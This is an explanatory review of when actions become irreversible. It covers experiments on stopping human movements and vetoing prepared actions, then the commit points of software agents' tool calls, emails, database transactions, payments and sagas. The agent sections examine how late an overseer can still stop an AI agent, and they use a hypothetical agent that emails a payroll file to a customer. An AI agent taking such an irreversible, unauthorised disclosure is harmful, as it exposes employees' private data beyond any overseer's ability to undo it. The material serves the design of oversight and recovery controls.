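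The timing of the decline varies less than the frequency of partial responses. Across 21 experiments or conditions from ten studies, Raud and colleagues found an average of 158 milliseconds, with a range of only 35 milliseconds, while partial responses occurred on 23 to 70 percent of successful stops. Newer results are broadly similar. In *Cortical Contributions to Attentional Orienting and Response Cancellation in Action Stopping* (Kemp, Salomoni and colleagues, 2026), 29 people pressed two buttons together and sometimes had to withhold one of them. Partial responses appeared on 39.5 percent of successful stops and peaked at 167 milliseconds. *Proactive cues facilitate faster action reprogramming, but not stopping* (Salomoni, Gronau and colleagues, 2023) reported an earlier decline, at 122 to 130 milliseconds, in a similar two-handed task with 37 people. When a cue showed people in advance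 which hand they might have to stop, partial responses fell from 20 to 15 percent of successful stops, but muscle activity declined only 8 milliseconds sooner.

Raud and colleagues doubt that the ballistic stage accounts for the whole gap between the muscle's stopping time and SSRT. If SSRT were the muscle's stopping time plus a fixed mechanical delay, the two measures should vary together closely from person to person, but across studies one explained only about 10 to 60 percent of the variation in the other. SSRT was also more closely tied to how fast people made ordinary responses, with a correlation of −0.61 compared with −0.33 for the muscle measure. The researchers suggest that SSRT partly reflects how people balance responding quickly against stopping reliably.

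They also undermine one of the arguments for the mechanical explanation. Jana and colleagues recalculated SSRT using the start of muscle activity instead of the key press, and counted partial responses as failed stops. The result, 157 milliseconds, was close to the time of the muscle's decline, as expected if the key accounts for the gap. But this calculation applies the race model to muscle activity, and Raud and colleagues found that the model predicts the timing of that activity badly. Partial responses, for instance, began on average 481 milliseconds after the go signal, while the model predicted 506. They advise against calculating SSRT this way. The remaining evidence for a mechanical delay is mainly the direct recordings, which show the muscle acting well before the key registers.

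Muscle recordings give a stopping time only for trials on which the muscle became active, so they miss stops that took effect earlier. They also do not show why the muscle activity declined; the brain may actively block the movement or merely stop supporting it. The opposing muscle is unlikely to be the cause, because several studies found that it became active after the original muscle had stopped. Weber and colleagues add that both SSRT and the muscle measure have low reliability when researchers retest the same people, which makes them better suited to comparing conditions than to ranking individuals.

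### Failed stops are weaker too

Muscle recordings suggest that stopping partly works even on failed stops, when a person presses the key despite a stop signal. In the study by Raud and colleagues, muscle activity peaked slightly lower on failed stops than on ordinary responses, at 11 units against 12. Salomoni and colleagues found a similar difference, 0.96 against 1.02 on their scale. In the magnetic-pulse study, the suppression of the resting arm also appeared on failed stops, but later relative to the muscle's activity than on successful ones.

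So on at least some failed stops, the stop process runs and weakens the key press without preventing it. The reduction is too small for anyone watching the key to notice.

### Releasing a button

Measuring the pressure on a button gives a more continuous view of the commit point than the button's own signal. In *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control*, Ramawat, Marc and colleagues (2024) fixed a force sensor to a mouse button and asked 19 people to hold the button down, then lift their finger when an arrow appeared. If a red octagon replaced the arrow, they had to keep pressing. Each person completed 1,200 trials.

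On ordinary trials, the pressure on the button began to fall 451 milliseconds after the arrow, but the computer did not register the release until 572 milliseconds, so the person had already been letting go for about 120 milliseconds. On some successful stops, the pressure started to fall and then rose again, but the usual scoring records no movement on these trials.

To locate the point of no return, Ramawat and colleagues compared the pressure at the moment when it was falling fastest. The sensor's signal at that moment was below 0.3 volts when people released the button and above 0.4 volts when they recovered in time. One volt corresponded to 2.4 newtons, so the boundary lay between about 0.7 and 1 newton.

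Ramawat and colleagues sorted the trials by how they ended and then compared the pressures, so the 0.3-volt threshold marks where completed and withdrawn releases differed. It does not prove that a stop must fail if it arrives when the reading is just below 0.3 volts. The value is also specific to this mouse and sensor.

Ramawat and colleagues compared the quarter of trials in which people pressed hardest before the arrow appeared with the quarter in which they pressed most lightly. After a firm press, people began to let go later, at 510 milliseconds instead of 476, and they stopped successfully on 55 percent of stop trials instead of 50. But the stop itself was no faster, at 177 milliseconds after a firm press and 172 after a light one. When ten of the participants repeated the task with prescribed high and low pressures, stopping speed again did not differ significantly. A firm press therefore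 seems to help in the same way as slowing down in expectation of a signal, by giving the stop process more time.

The sensor detected the stop at 172 milliseconds, while the SSRT was 260. In six people who also had electrodes on the muscle that lifts the finger, the muscle responded at 122 milliseconds, the pressure responded at 171, and the SSRT was 262. The same stop can therefore have three different latencies, depending on where the researcher measures it.

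### Stopping an arm that is already moving

Pressing a key is so quick that it can hardly be stopped once the finger is moving, but reaching for something takes longer. In their second experiment, Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues had 20 people move a computer mouse about 10 centimetres towards one of two targets. The movement itself lasted around 400 milliseconds, and a stop signal appeared on a quarter of trials.

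The program adjusted the timing of the signal so that the cursor left its starting square on about half of the stop trials. In an ordinary stop-signal experiment, these trials would all count as failures. But in earlier work with the same task, people halted before the target on about 96 percent of stop trials. The researchers assume that the stop process never started on the stop trials where the cursor reached the target.

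Halting the moving arm required braking it as well as ending the original command. The opposing shoulder muscle began to brake the arm about 195 milliseconds after the stop signal, and the muscle driving the movement became inactive at about 212 milliseconds. The arm reached its highest speed at about 272 milliseconds and then slowed down.

Whether someone stopped in time therefore depends on what counts as completing the action. Half of these attempts to stop came too late if the action is complete on leaving the starting square, but nearly all succeeded if it is complete only on reaching the target, which puts the commit point several hundred milliseconds later.

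## Can people veto an action they have already begun to prepare?

In the stop-signal experiments, an arrow or a target told people when to move. People also move without any cue, and the brain then shows signs of preparation a second or more before the muscles act. Several experiments have tested whether people can still cancel a movement during this period, and they can until roughly a fifth of a second before the muscles become active. Researchers disagree about what this limit measures and about whether cancelling in time is an exercise of free will.

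### Libet's veto

In 1965, Kornhuber and Deecke described the *readiness potential*, a slow electrical change over the brain's motor areas that precedes self-initiated movements. Their first published curve averaged 512 movements of the left hand. According to *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment* (Schultze-Kraft, 2016), the potential starts more than a second before the movement and at first grows slowly and equally on both sides of the head. About 400 milliseconds before a hand movement, it steepens and becomes stronger on the side opposite the hand.

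The physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues compared this signal with people's awareness of wanting to move. In their 1983 experiment, people flexed a wrist whenever they felt like it and noted the position of a moving clock hand when they first felt the urge. Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2016), in *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act*, summarise the timings:

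| Event | Time before the movement |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins | 550 ms |
| Person reports first feeling the urge | 200 ms |

The brain therefore seemed to start preparing about 350 milliseconds before the person was aware of wanting to move. Many people took this as evidence that conscious intentions do not cause actions.

Libet looked for a role that conscious will could still play. Reimer (2022) recounts in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?* that some of Libet's participants reported suppressing an urge to move. Libet later instructed people to cancel a movement they had prepared for a prearranged time, and found that they could do so in the last 100 to 200 milliseconds before that time. He proposed that unconscious brain activity starts an action but that the conscious mind can still let it proceed or veto it, an idea often called "free won't". He also held that the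 veto need not arise from earlier unconscious activity.

These experiments could not show that a veto had taken place, because a person who does not move may have cancelled an intention at the last moment or may never have formed one. Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) warn in *There Is No Free Won't* that people may decide in advance not to act, which leaves nothing to inhibit. Schultze-Kraft adds that it is unnatural to decide to move and then immediately change one's mind.

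### A race against a computer

Schultze-Kraft and colleagues in Berlin had a computer decide when participants should stop, instead of letting them choose. They trained it to detect the readiness potential as it developed and to show a stop signal immediately. They excluded two of the twelve participants because the computer could hardly detect their weak readiness potentials.

Each participant sat facing a screen with the right foot just in front of a pedal. When a circle on the screen turned green, they had to wait two seconds and could then press the pedal at any time, unless the circle turned red. Pressing before it turned red earned them a bonus, which was larger the longer they had waited. Electrodes on the calf recorded when the muscle became active, which Schultze-Kraft counted as the start of the movement. The pedal went down about 300 milliseconds later.

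In the first stage, the red light came at random times. The researchers used the recordings from this stage to train the computer. From then on, the computer examined the latest 1.2 seconds of brain activity every 10 milliseconds. In the second stage, the computer turned the light red whenever it detected a readiness potential, but the participants did not know this. Before the third stage, the researchers told them that the computer was trying to predict their movements and asked them to be unpredictable.

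| Outcome of the trial | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed the pedal before any red light | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed it despite a red light | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Muscle became active after the red light, but no press | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Red light and no sign of movement | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

The computer caught people far more often than the random signals did. After people were told about the computer, their readiness potentials kept the same shape and they escaped detection no more often. However, each person made only about a hundred more movements in the third stage, so more practice might have helped.

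People almost never moved if the red light came more than 200 milliseconds before their calf muscle would have become active. If it came later, they could not avoid starting to move, although they could sometimes stop before pressing the pedal. Once the muscle was active, they had little chance of stopping in time. Schultze-Kraft therefore describes two points of no return, one for starting the movement and one for completing it.

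Nobody moved after the early red lights, perhaps because the computer had raised a false alarm and there was no movement to cancel. The researchers checked this in two ways. In one, the computer recorded the moment of detection but left the light green on 40 percent of the trials in the second and third stages. On these trials, it often detected a movement more than 200 milliseconds before it began, so some early red lights probably did come on when people were about to move.

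The second check used another sign of preparation, a weakening of certain brain rhythms that begins before a movement and has a different origin in the brain from the readiness potential. A classifier trained to detect this sign was 58.9 percent accurate before red lights that were not followed by movement, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy was 50.5 percent for the random red lights of the first stage and about 65 percent when people started to move. At least some of the trials without movement were therefore real cancellations, although the test is too weak to identify which ones.

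### Other measurements of the limit

Matsuhashi and Hallett estimated the point of no return in 2008 without detecting preparation. Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2019) explain the method in *Probing for Intentions*. People move whenever they like while tones sound at random times. If they already intend to move when they hear a tone, they must cancel the movement. Otherwise, they ignore the tone.

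The researchers then look at how long before each movement a tone had sounded. Tones are common well before a movement, because people had no intention to move yet and ignored them. Closer to the movement there is a gap, because people who heard a tone at that stage cancelled and no movement followed. Tones appear again immediately before the movement, when people intended to move but could no longer stop. The gap ends at the point of no return, which Matsuhashi and Hallett put at about 130 milliseconds before the movement.

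In a 2016 experiment by Verbaarschot and colleagues, twelve people looked at landscape photographs and pressed a button with either thumb to bring up the next one. The same method gave an average of 252 milliseconds (standard deviation 150), with individual estimates from 80 to 670 milliseconds. The one person at 670 accounts for much of the difference from the Berlin result, since the median of the twelve estimates is 202 milliseconds.

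Some of this spread is probably because the task was difficult. Six of the twelve participants found it hard to judge whether they had been intending to press when the tone sounded, and three said the tone sometimes made them want to press.

*Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025), a separate study with a similar title, gave 24 students a simpler rule. They pressed a key whenever they liked after about three seconds, but if they heard a tone, they had to hold back whatever they had been intending to do. Of the presses that followed a tone within a second, 65 percent came in the first 250 milliseconds, compared with the 25 percent expected from an even spread. These early presses were mostly ones that people could no longer stop, while the later ones look like lapses of attention.

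| Study | Signal to stop | Latest time at which it works | Counted back from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsuhashi and Hallett | Tone | about 130 ms | start of the movement |
| Schultze-Kraft | Red light | about 200 ms | activity in the calf muscle |
| Verbaarschot and colleagues | Tone | 252 ms on average | button press |
| Gavenas and colleagues | Tone | about 250 ms | key press |

The figures differ partly because the studies measure from different events. A limit measured back from the key press should be longer than one measured back from the start of muscle activity, which comes before the press.

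### A stage of the action or the speed of the person stopping

A person needs about 200 milliseconds to respond to any stop signal, as the stop-signal reaction times (SSRTs) measured by Jana and colleagues show. That delay could account for these results, so they don't show that a movement itself becomes unstoppable 200 milliseconds before it starts.

Schultze-Kraft likewise attributes the limit to the time the stop process needs to catch up with the movement. A command takes only 25 to 30 milliseconds to travel from the motor cortex to the calf, so travel time cannot account for the full 200 milliseconds.

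If this is correct, the same movement has a different point of no return for each person who tries to stop it. Suppose a movement can no longer be stopped once the command leaves the brain, 30 milliseconds before the muscle becomes active. The durations below are invented.

| Time needed to turn the red light into a stop | Latest time at which the red light works |
|---|---|
| 120 ms | 150 ms before the muscle acts |
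| 170 ms | 200 ms before |
| 270 ms | 300 ms before |

The commit point is the same in all three rows, but the last stopping moment changes. An experiment that varies only the timing of the red light can measure this difference, but not how much each part contributes to it.

Schultze-Kraft concludes that the brain has a final ballistic stage. The duel does not establish this, because the results would look the same if people could cancel a movement until the command left the brain but needed most of 200 milliseconds to do so. The force recordings by Ramawat and colleagues are better evidence for a real threshold, but in them it comes after the finger has begun to let go.

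The limit is also not a sharp cutoff. Schultze-Kraft sorted the stop signals into 100-millisecond intervals and describes a gradual transition between those that came in time to prevent the press and those that did not. One would expect this if people take longer to stop on some trials than on others.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring both the SSRT and the point of no return in the same people. If the limit depends on the speed of stopping, people who stop more slowly should need an earlier red light. The 2016 experiment by Verbaarschot and colleagues comes closest to this test. Its participants took an average of 295 milliseconds to press a button when they heard a tone, which is close to their average point of no return of 252 milliseconds. But similar averages do not show that the two measures vary together from person to person, and the tone task measured how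 quickly people start a press rather than how quickly they stop one.

Schultze-Kraft suggests another experiment, in which a magnetic pulse to the brain would replace the red light. A pulse that interrupted the movement directly would save the time people need to see the light and respond to it. If a pulse could still stop the movement much less than 200 milliseconds before it began, reaction time would account for most of the limit.

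He also points out that people in Libet's experiment reported feeling the urge to move 200 milliseconds before they moved, the same as the point of no return in the duel, and that both might mark an internal signal to go. This is weak support for a fixed stage, because the reported time depends heavily on how researchers ask. In the 2016 experiment, the same people placed their intention 145 milliseconds before the press when they used a clock and 2.17 seconds before it when tones interrupted them.

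Deecke, who helped discover the readiness potential, and Soekadar objected that the movements in the duel were not really self-initiated, because the coloured lights and time limits influenced when people moved. A truly spontaneous action might have a different point of no return. Reimer reports this objection but does not pursue it. The objection would matter a good deal if the point of no return were a stage in the preparation of spontaneous actions, but it should matter less if that point mostly depends on how long a person needs to react to a red light.

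### Does the readiness potential mark a decision?

Libet's argument assumes that the readiness potential begins when the brain unconsciously decides to move. Accumulator models offer another explanation. In the *stochastic accumulator*, which Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012, activity in the brain drifts up and down at random, and a movement starts when it happens to cross a threshold. Gavenas and colleagues simulated it with an equation that amounts to

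change in activity = (I − k × activity) × time step + random noise.

The constant I is a weak push towards moving, and k is a leak that pulls the activity back down. With the values they used, 0.11 for I and 0.5 for k, the activity would settle at 0.11 / 0.5 = 0.22 without noise. That is below the threshold of 0.298, so a movement occurs only when noise raises the activity to the threshold.

This model produces a readiness potential without any early decision. Researchers line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before it. Since every movement began when the activity crossed the threshold from below, the activity was, on average, rising just beforehand. The average is therefore a smooth ramp that seems to have a beginning, although nothing in particular happened at that moment. It leaves out the times when the activity rose in the same way but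 fell back without a movement.

A ramp alone does not prove that this model is right. The *linear ballistic accumulator*, in which activity climbs steadily at a rate that differs from trial to trial, can produce a similar curve.

Gavenas and colleagues tested the models by asking people, after each tone, whether they had been preparing to move when it sounded. If the readiness potential reflected a decision that people could notice, it should have been larger before the tones to which they answered yes. It was no larger in the 20 people whose recordings the researchers analysed, and the data were about 11 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. A clear readiness potential did precede the tones that came too late for people to hold back their movement.

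Earlier experiments had found a readiness potential before the tone when people said they were preparing to move. Gavenas and colleagues suspect that the averages in those experiments included trials in which the movement had already become unstoppable. When they added such trials to their own "yes" trials, a readiness potential appeared there too. The only model they tried that matched their recordings combined the stochastic accumulator with the assumption that people answer according to whether the activity continues to rise just after the tone.

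These findings come from one group of students who each gave about 20 "yes" answers, and the researchers tuned some of the models by hand. In another experiment, a computer sounded the tone when it detected a readiness potential, and people were then more likely to say they were preparing. The question remains open, but it is no longer safe to treat the start of the readiness potential as the moment of decision.

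This changes what the duel shows about early cancellations. When the red light came half a second before a likely movement, the person may have had no decision to cancel, and the activity might have subsided anyway. Schultze-Kraft accepts that his data do not show whether people decided 1,000 or 200 milliseconds before moving. The brain rhythms are somewhat better evidence that preparation was under way, since Gavenas and colleagues found that one of them, the beta rhythm, did differ with people's answers. Whatever the early activity means, red lights in the last 200 milliseconds before movement came too late to keep the muscle still.

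The readiness potential may also be of little use for understanding deliberate actions. The review *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments suggesting that the potential precedes arbitrary choices but not deliberate ones.

### Is the veto free?

A veto can preserve free will in Libet's sense only if it does not itself begin in unconscious brain activity. Filevich and colleagues tested this by looking for brain activity before a decision to hold back. On each trial, a coloured circle signalled whether people should press a key at once, press it after the shortest possible delay, or choose freely between the two.

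In 13 people, electrical activity at the top of the head differed depending on what they later did in the free choices, and was stronger before the fast presses. The difference appeared between 150 and 50 milliseconds before the circle, when people did not yet know they would have a choice. Filevich and colleagues conclude that last-moment decisions to inhibit may depend on unconscious preparation, just as decisions to act seem to.

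However, the experiment has a weakness in that the researchers did not ask people what they had chosen. They sorted each person's free choices by speed and counted the slower half as inhibited. Someone whose brain happened to be less prepared when the circle appeared might have pressed more slowly without deciding to hold back. The researchers included the instructed trials for comparison because they reasoned that an explicit instruction would override such small fluctuations. Even so, what they called inhibition was a short delay, and everyone still pressed the key.

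Even if a veto has unconscious causes, it may still be free, depending on what freedom requires. The psychologist Max Velmans argued against Libet that a veto could be a person's own free choice even if it began unconsciously and only later became conscious. Libet replied that the person would then merely be aware of a choice the brain had made. In this reply, Libet treats the person and the brain as separate. Later researchers mostly reject that separation, and *Predict or classify*, a modelling study, treats the veto as the work of specific brain networks.

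Reimer argues that the Berlin researchers reject Libet's immaterial mind but keep his picture of a person acting on their own brain. The researchers compared the readiness potential to the first domino in a row and asked whether the person could still remove a later one, which places the person outside the row. Reimer thinks people in the duel simply intended to press the pedal, saw the red light, and then intended to keep still instead. If the new intention took effect too slowly, the old one made the foot twitch. In Reimer's view, the brain's stop and go processes accompany this change of mind, but the person does not operate them.

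His account fits the timings as well as the original does, so the experiment cannot show which is right. He also notes that people in the duel responded to a computer, whereas Libet's participants cancelled spontaneously. Stopping at a red light may not be a veto in Libet's sense, since the person is following an instruction and need not be resisting an urge.

Schultze-Kraft deliberately used an outside signal, a red light, to tell people to stop. If a spontaneous veto grows out of earlier brain activity, as the work of Filevich and colleagues suggests, it can't show how much control people still have over an action once they have begun to prepare it. The red light gives them a reason to stop that did not come from the same preparation. The duel is therefore a better test of timing than Libet's experiment, but a worse test of whether people restrain themselves freely.

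Whether a veto is free is a separate question from whether it comes in time, since a free veto can be too late and a fully determined one can be early enough. For an overseer outside the agent, only the timing matters, because the order has to take effect before the commit point whatever caused the overseer to give it. The duel is similar in one respect, because a monitor detected signs of an action and sent a signal to stop from outside. But the person who was about to act also had to carry out the stop, so the measured limit depends partly on how quickly that person could do so. An overseer who can block the action directly would face a different limit.

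### Acting on predicted intentions

A computer that can detect that someone is about to act could also be used to speed the action up. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) describes an attempt to do this for emergency braking. Eighteen people in a driving simulator followed 20 metres behind another car at 100 kilometres an hour and had to brake hard whenever it did. The system combined brain and muscle recordings with pedal movements, and could recognise the intention to brake about 130 milliseconds sooner. At that speed, this would shorten the braking distance by 3.66 metres.

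The same group, which included Schultze-Kraft, warns against using predictions in this way for critical actions. The duel had shown that people can cancel a movement after the brain signals that predict it have appeared. A driver about to brake may realise that steering around the obstacle would be better, but it is too late to reconsider if the car has already braked based on the prediction. The system gains its 130 milliseconds by committing to the action earlier, which leaves the driver that much less time to veto it.

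The system also couldn't wait until the driver was past the point of no return. Blankertz and colleagues expect that point to vary from one occasion to the next, and think it may be impossible to tell in a single case whether someone has passed it. Less was at stake in the duel, where the same kind of prediction triggered a stop. When the computer was wrong, the participant only lost the chance to press a pedal on that trial.

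## At which step does a software agent's action become final?

A software agent's action usually becomes final when a system outside the overseer's control accepts the request. When that happens depends on the action, and often on how the software is set up. This point of no return is easier to find in software than in a person, because engineers can inspect the separate programs an agent's action passes through, while researchers have to infer where the point lies between a person's brain and muscles.

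### The stages of a tool call

In this example, an agent is about to email a company's payroll file to a customer. The table follows its tool call from the model's reasoning to the customer opening the file and perhaps forwarding it.

| Stage | What a stop can still do | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons | End the request to the model | Operator of the agent |
| The model writes the call | Discard the call | Operator of the agent |
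| The harness checks and dispatches the call | Refuse it or hold it | Operator, or whoever approves actions |
| The request travels | Send a cancellation, which may come too late | Operator, if the tool cooperates |
| The remote service accepts it | Cancel, if the service allows it | Remote service |
| The effects spread | Correct or compensate | Recipients, banks, courts |

Before dispatch, the action is only text inside software that the operator controls, and the harness can discard a finished tool call as easily as an unfinished one. But an overseer who acts this early has less evidence. *Cordon* sorts existing controls into five stages, from defences that act before the model has planned anything to recovery after the effect. Early controls can prevent damage, but they rely on predicting what the agent is likely to do. Evidence of what it did is available only later, when it may be too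 late to prevent the damage.

Once the harness has sent a request to a tool, killing the agent's process does not recall it. The harness can only send a second message asking the tool to cancel. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, a server should stop work when it receives a cancellation, but it may ignore the message if the work is already finished or cannot be cancelled. The specification released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) warns that the work may finish before the cancellation arrives.

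A cancellation can also hide the fact that an action went through. Under the protocol, software that cancels a request should ignore any response that arrives afterwards. If the payroll email had already gone out, that rule would apply to its confirmation, so the screen could show the request as cancelled even though the customer had the file.

For slow operations, a server can return a reference to the work instead of a result. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* explains that the agent's software can then check progress and ask the server to cancel the work. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that a tool call that returns an error still counts as "completed", so that status doesn't show that the call succeeded.

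### An email

Internet mail is explicitly handed over when the receiving server replies "250 OK" after the sending server has transmitted the message. With this reply, the receiving server accepts responsibility for delivering the message or passing it on, according to the section *Reliable Mail Receipt* of the internet standard RFC 1123.

Before that, the email may wait in the outgoing queue of the sender's company, where a mail administrator could delete it even though the agent's tool could not. The same email can therefore be past the commit point for one overseer but not for another, depending on what each controls.

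Some mail programs wait before sending a message. Gmail lets the sender choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*, though the screen already shows "Message sent" during that period. In the invented timeline for the payroll email, a 30-second window would move the commit point from 3.75 to 33.75 seconds. If a stop order still needed 0.60 seconds to take effect, the latest time to issue it would move from 3.15 to 33.15 seconds, which gives a person a realistic chance to stop the email. An agent that passes its email straight to a mail server gets no such window unless its own software provides one.

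Once the Undo Send window closes, a Gmail user cannot recall the message, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. Microsoft's Exchange can remove a delivered message, but only within one organisation, according to *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*. *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* announced an extension for August and September 2026 to other organisations that list the sender's organisation as a trusted partner. A customer with a private email address would still keep the payroll file.

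### A deletion

A database can make the deletion of a row provisional by including it in a *transaction*, a group of changes that either all take effect or all leave no trace. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) traces the idea to contract law, where the parties negotiate for as long as they like and become bound at a single moment, by a signature or a handshake.

While a transaction is open, the database logs the old and new versions of each changed value. If the agent deletes a table of customers and an overseer then aborts the transaction, the database uses the log to put the rows back. The transaction commits when the database writes a commit record to the log. Outside an explicit transaction, many databases commit each command as soon as it finishes, so the overseer can stop a command only while it is running.

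An agent's change to a database becomes final when the transaction containing it commits. Until then, the database hides the change from other transactions, so it can be withdrawn without affecting them. After the commit, other transactions can use the change, and the only remedy is a further transaction that corrects it. If changes could still be withdrawn at that point, nobody could rely on the data. Suppose an agent wrongly reduces a stock count from 50 to 10, and another program sees the 10 and orders more goods. Withdrawing the agent's change would mean withdrawing the order as well, and the supplier may already have shipped the goods.

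Some actions affect things outside the database, and no log can reverse them. Gray calls these *real* actions and gives cash dispensers and airplane wings as examples. The software has to record them as intentions and carry them out only when the transaction commits. An engineer can therefore choose where the commit point falls, for example by programming a cash dispenser to wait until every check on the account has finished.

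After the deletion has committed, recovery depends on what else the database's owner has kept.

| What exists | What the owner can recover |
|---|---|
| An older copy and the log of later changes | The table as it was just before the deletion |
| An older copy only | The table as it was when the copy was made |
| Neither | Nothing, unless another system holds the data |

Undoing an agent's action can erase work that other people have done since. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file. Whenever someone else had changed the file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work. Merging the versions kept the later work if the edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they overlapped, the program had to leave the conflict unresolved. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also erased a row that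 someone had since added. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a check against that state would have found nothing wrong.

A log that records the size of a change can sometimes avoid this problem. Suppose an account holds $100, an agent wrongly takes out $30, and the customer then deposits $50, which leaves $120. Restoring the old balance of $100 would lose the deposit, but adding back $30 gives the correct $150. This works because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order, which is not true of edits to a paragraph.

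### A payment

A card payment normally has three stages. First, the bank that issued the card *authorises* the payment by setting the money aside. The merchant then *captures* the payment by claiming that money. Finally, the banks *settle* it by moving the money between them, often a day or more later.

| Stage reached | Available remedy | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet submitted | Withhold the request | Agent's overseer |
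| Authorised | Release the money, or let the hold expire | Merchant |
| Captured | Cancel before settlement where the payment service allows it, otherwise refund | Merchant |
| Settled | Refund, or dispute the charge | Merchant, or the cardholder through the bank |

Khan treats payment capture as the commit point, which fits an agent that works for the merchant. If a hotel's agent authorises a card at check-in and captures the payment at check-out, its overseer has days to intervene. An agent that shops on someone's behalf reaches the commit point earlier, when it submits the card details, because its overseer then needs the merchant's help to stop the payment. Many online shops authorise and capture in a single request, so there may be no gap between the two steps.

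A refund is a new payment in the opposite direction. It can fail or arrive late, and the merchant may keep a fee. The University of Washington's *Compensating Transactions*, a database lecture slide, lists some money transfers among the actions that a later transaction can't fully undo.

### When several systems have to commit together

Suppose a task changes records in three databases on different computers. If two commit and the third fails, the records are inconsistent. *Two-phase commit* prevents this by giving all three databases one commit point. Gray compares it to a wedding, in which the minister asks each partner for consent before declaring them married.

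*Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) sets out the rules for committing a transaction across several databases. Each database begins in a *working* state, in which it may abort on its own. When it is ready, it enters a *prepared* state, reports this to a coordinator, and must then wait for the coordinator's decision. The coordinator commits only after every database has reported that it is prepared, and until then it can still abort the whole transaction.

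With N databases, the procedure normally takes 3N − 1 messages, or eight for three databases. Assume each message takes 50 milliseconds:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | One database is prepared and reports to the coordinator |
| 50 ms | The coordinator asks the others to prepare |
| 100 ms | The others are prepared and reply |
| 150 ms | The coordinator decides to commit |
| 200 ms | The databases learn of the decision |

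A stop order has to reach the coordinator within 150 milliseconds. Sending it to a database that is already prepared has no effect, because that database can no longer abort the transaction on its own. Between 150 and 200 milliseconds, the transaction is final even though none of the databases has received the coordinator's decision yet.

Killing the coordinator doesn't reliably stop the transaction either. If it fails when all the databases are prepared, they can't determine whether it had decided to commit, and they must wait until someone repairs it. Gray and Lamport propose using several coordinators, which continue as long as a majority of them work. This prevents the databases from getting stuck, but it also means an overseer can't stop the transaction by disabling one machine.

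An agent's tools rarely enter a prepared state and wait for a common decision. Hotel, airline and mail systems, for example, do not. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, a system for managing agents' side effects, conclude that software running on top of such tools cannot ensure that either all of their effects happen or none do. If it releases two irreversible actions, one may succeed and the other fail.

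### Compensating for completed steps

When separate organisations carry out the steps, each step commits independently. The usual solution is a *saga*, in which every step has a compensating action that software can run if a later step fails. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces the term to work by Garcia-Molina and Salem in 1987. Gray had already described the method using the example of a travel agent, who cannot abort a flight booking after the airline has confirmed it but can cancel it with a second transaction. Each completed step records how to reverse it. As a last resort, the compensating action might only send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

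A saga often contains a *pivot*, which Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* describes as the point of no return. Before the pivot, the software can back out by compensating for the completed steps. After it, the software must continue, retrying any failed step until it succeeds. For example, if a shop has irrevocably taken a customer's money, it should ship the goods. An overseer who halts the agent at that stage prevents no harm and leaves the customer without the goods.

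Mohammadi and colleagues apply this to an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. The system makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, though the hotel charges a cancellation fee. It holds the email and notifies the agent that it is queued. If a booking fails, the system cancels the others and discards the email. In one test, it blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 valid ones.

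The system was also tested on customer-service tasks in which each tool call had a 30 percent chance of a fault. Agents using it completed 17 of 30 tasks (57 percent) without leftover effects. Most alternatives, including one that relied on compensation alone, completed between 0 and 7 percent. A method that restored a saved checkpoint and replayed the work did about as well as the system, with 16 of 30. However, restoring an agent's memory does not take back an email it has sent, and if the agent no longer has a record of the email, it may send it again. *Always-On Agents* lists such duplicates among the dangers of restarting an agent.

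Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* warns that compensation may fail partway and need a person to finish it. The guide advises engineers to put irreversible steps after all the important checks. An agent can also make mistakes when deciding how to compensate. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM creates the compensating actions when it plans the work, so they depend on what a language model generates. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that the model may hallucinate them.

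### What can be undone

These cases suggest a classification by what can happen after the commit point. *Revisable by Design* separates actions that change nothing from three classes of actions that do:

| Class | What is possible afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Renaming a private file |
| Compensable | Another action leads to an acceptable state, though not the earlier one | Booking a hotel that charges for cancellation |
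| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Emailing salaries to a stranger |

The class depends on the circumstances as well as the action. Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring a state exactly: a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever restores it has the authority to do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Even a tool with a documented undo can fail these conditions. In their tests, the standard command for undoing a commit in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, did not restore everything when a merge was pending.

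They also classified 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that did more than read, 115 (57 percent) went into the most severe of five classes, which includes delivering information to outsiders. These ratings are drafts made with AI assistance, and they cover the tools available rather than how often agents use them. One author, also with AI assistance, reviewed 148 of the ratings and agreed with 75. He chose a more severe class for 67 and a milder one for 6, so the draft ratings may understate how hard the tools' effects are to undo.

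Disclosed information fails the third condition permanently. Deleting a message removes a copy, but the people who read it still know what it said. A company can sometimes make leaked information useless, for instance by replacing a password, but it cannot do this with information such as its employees' salaries.

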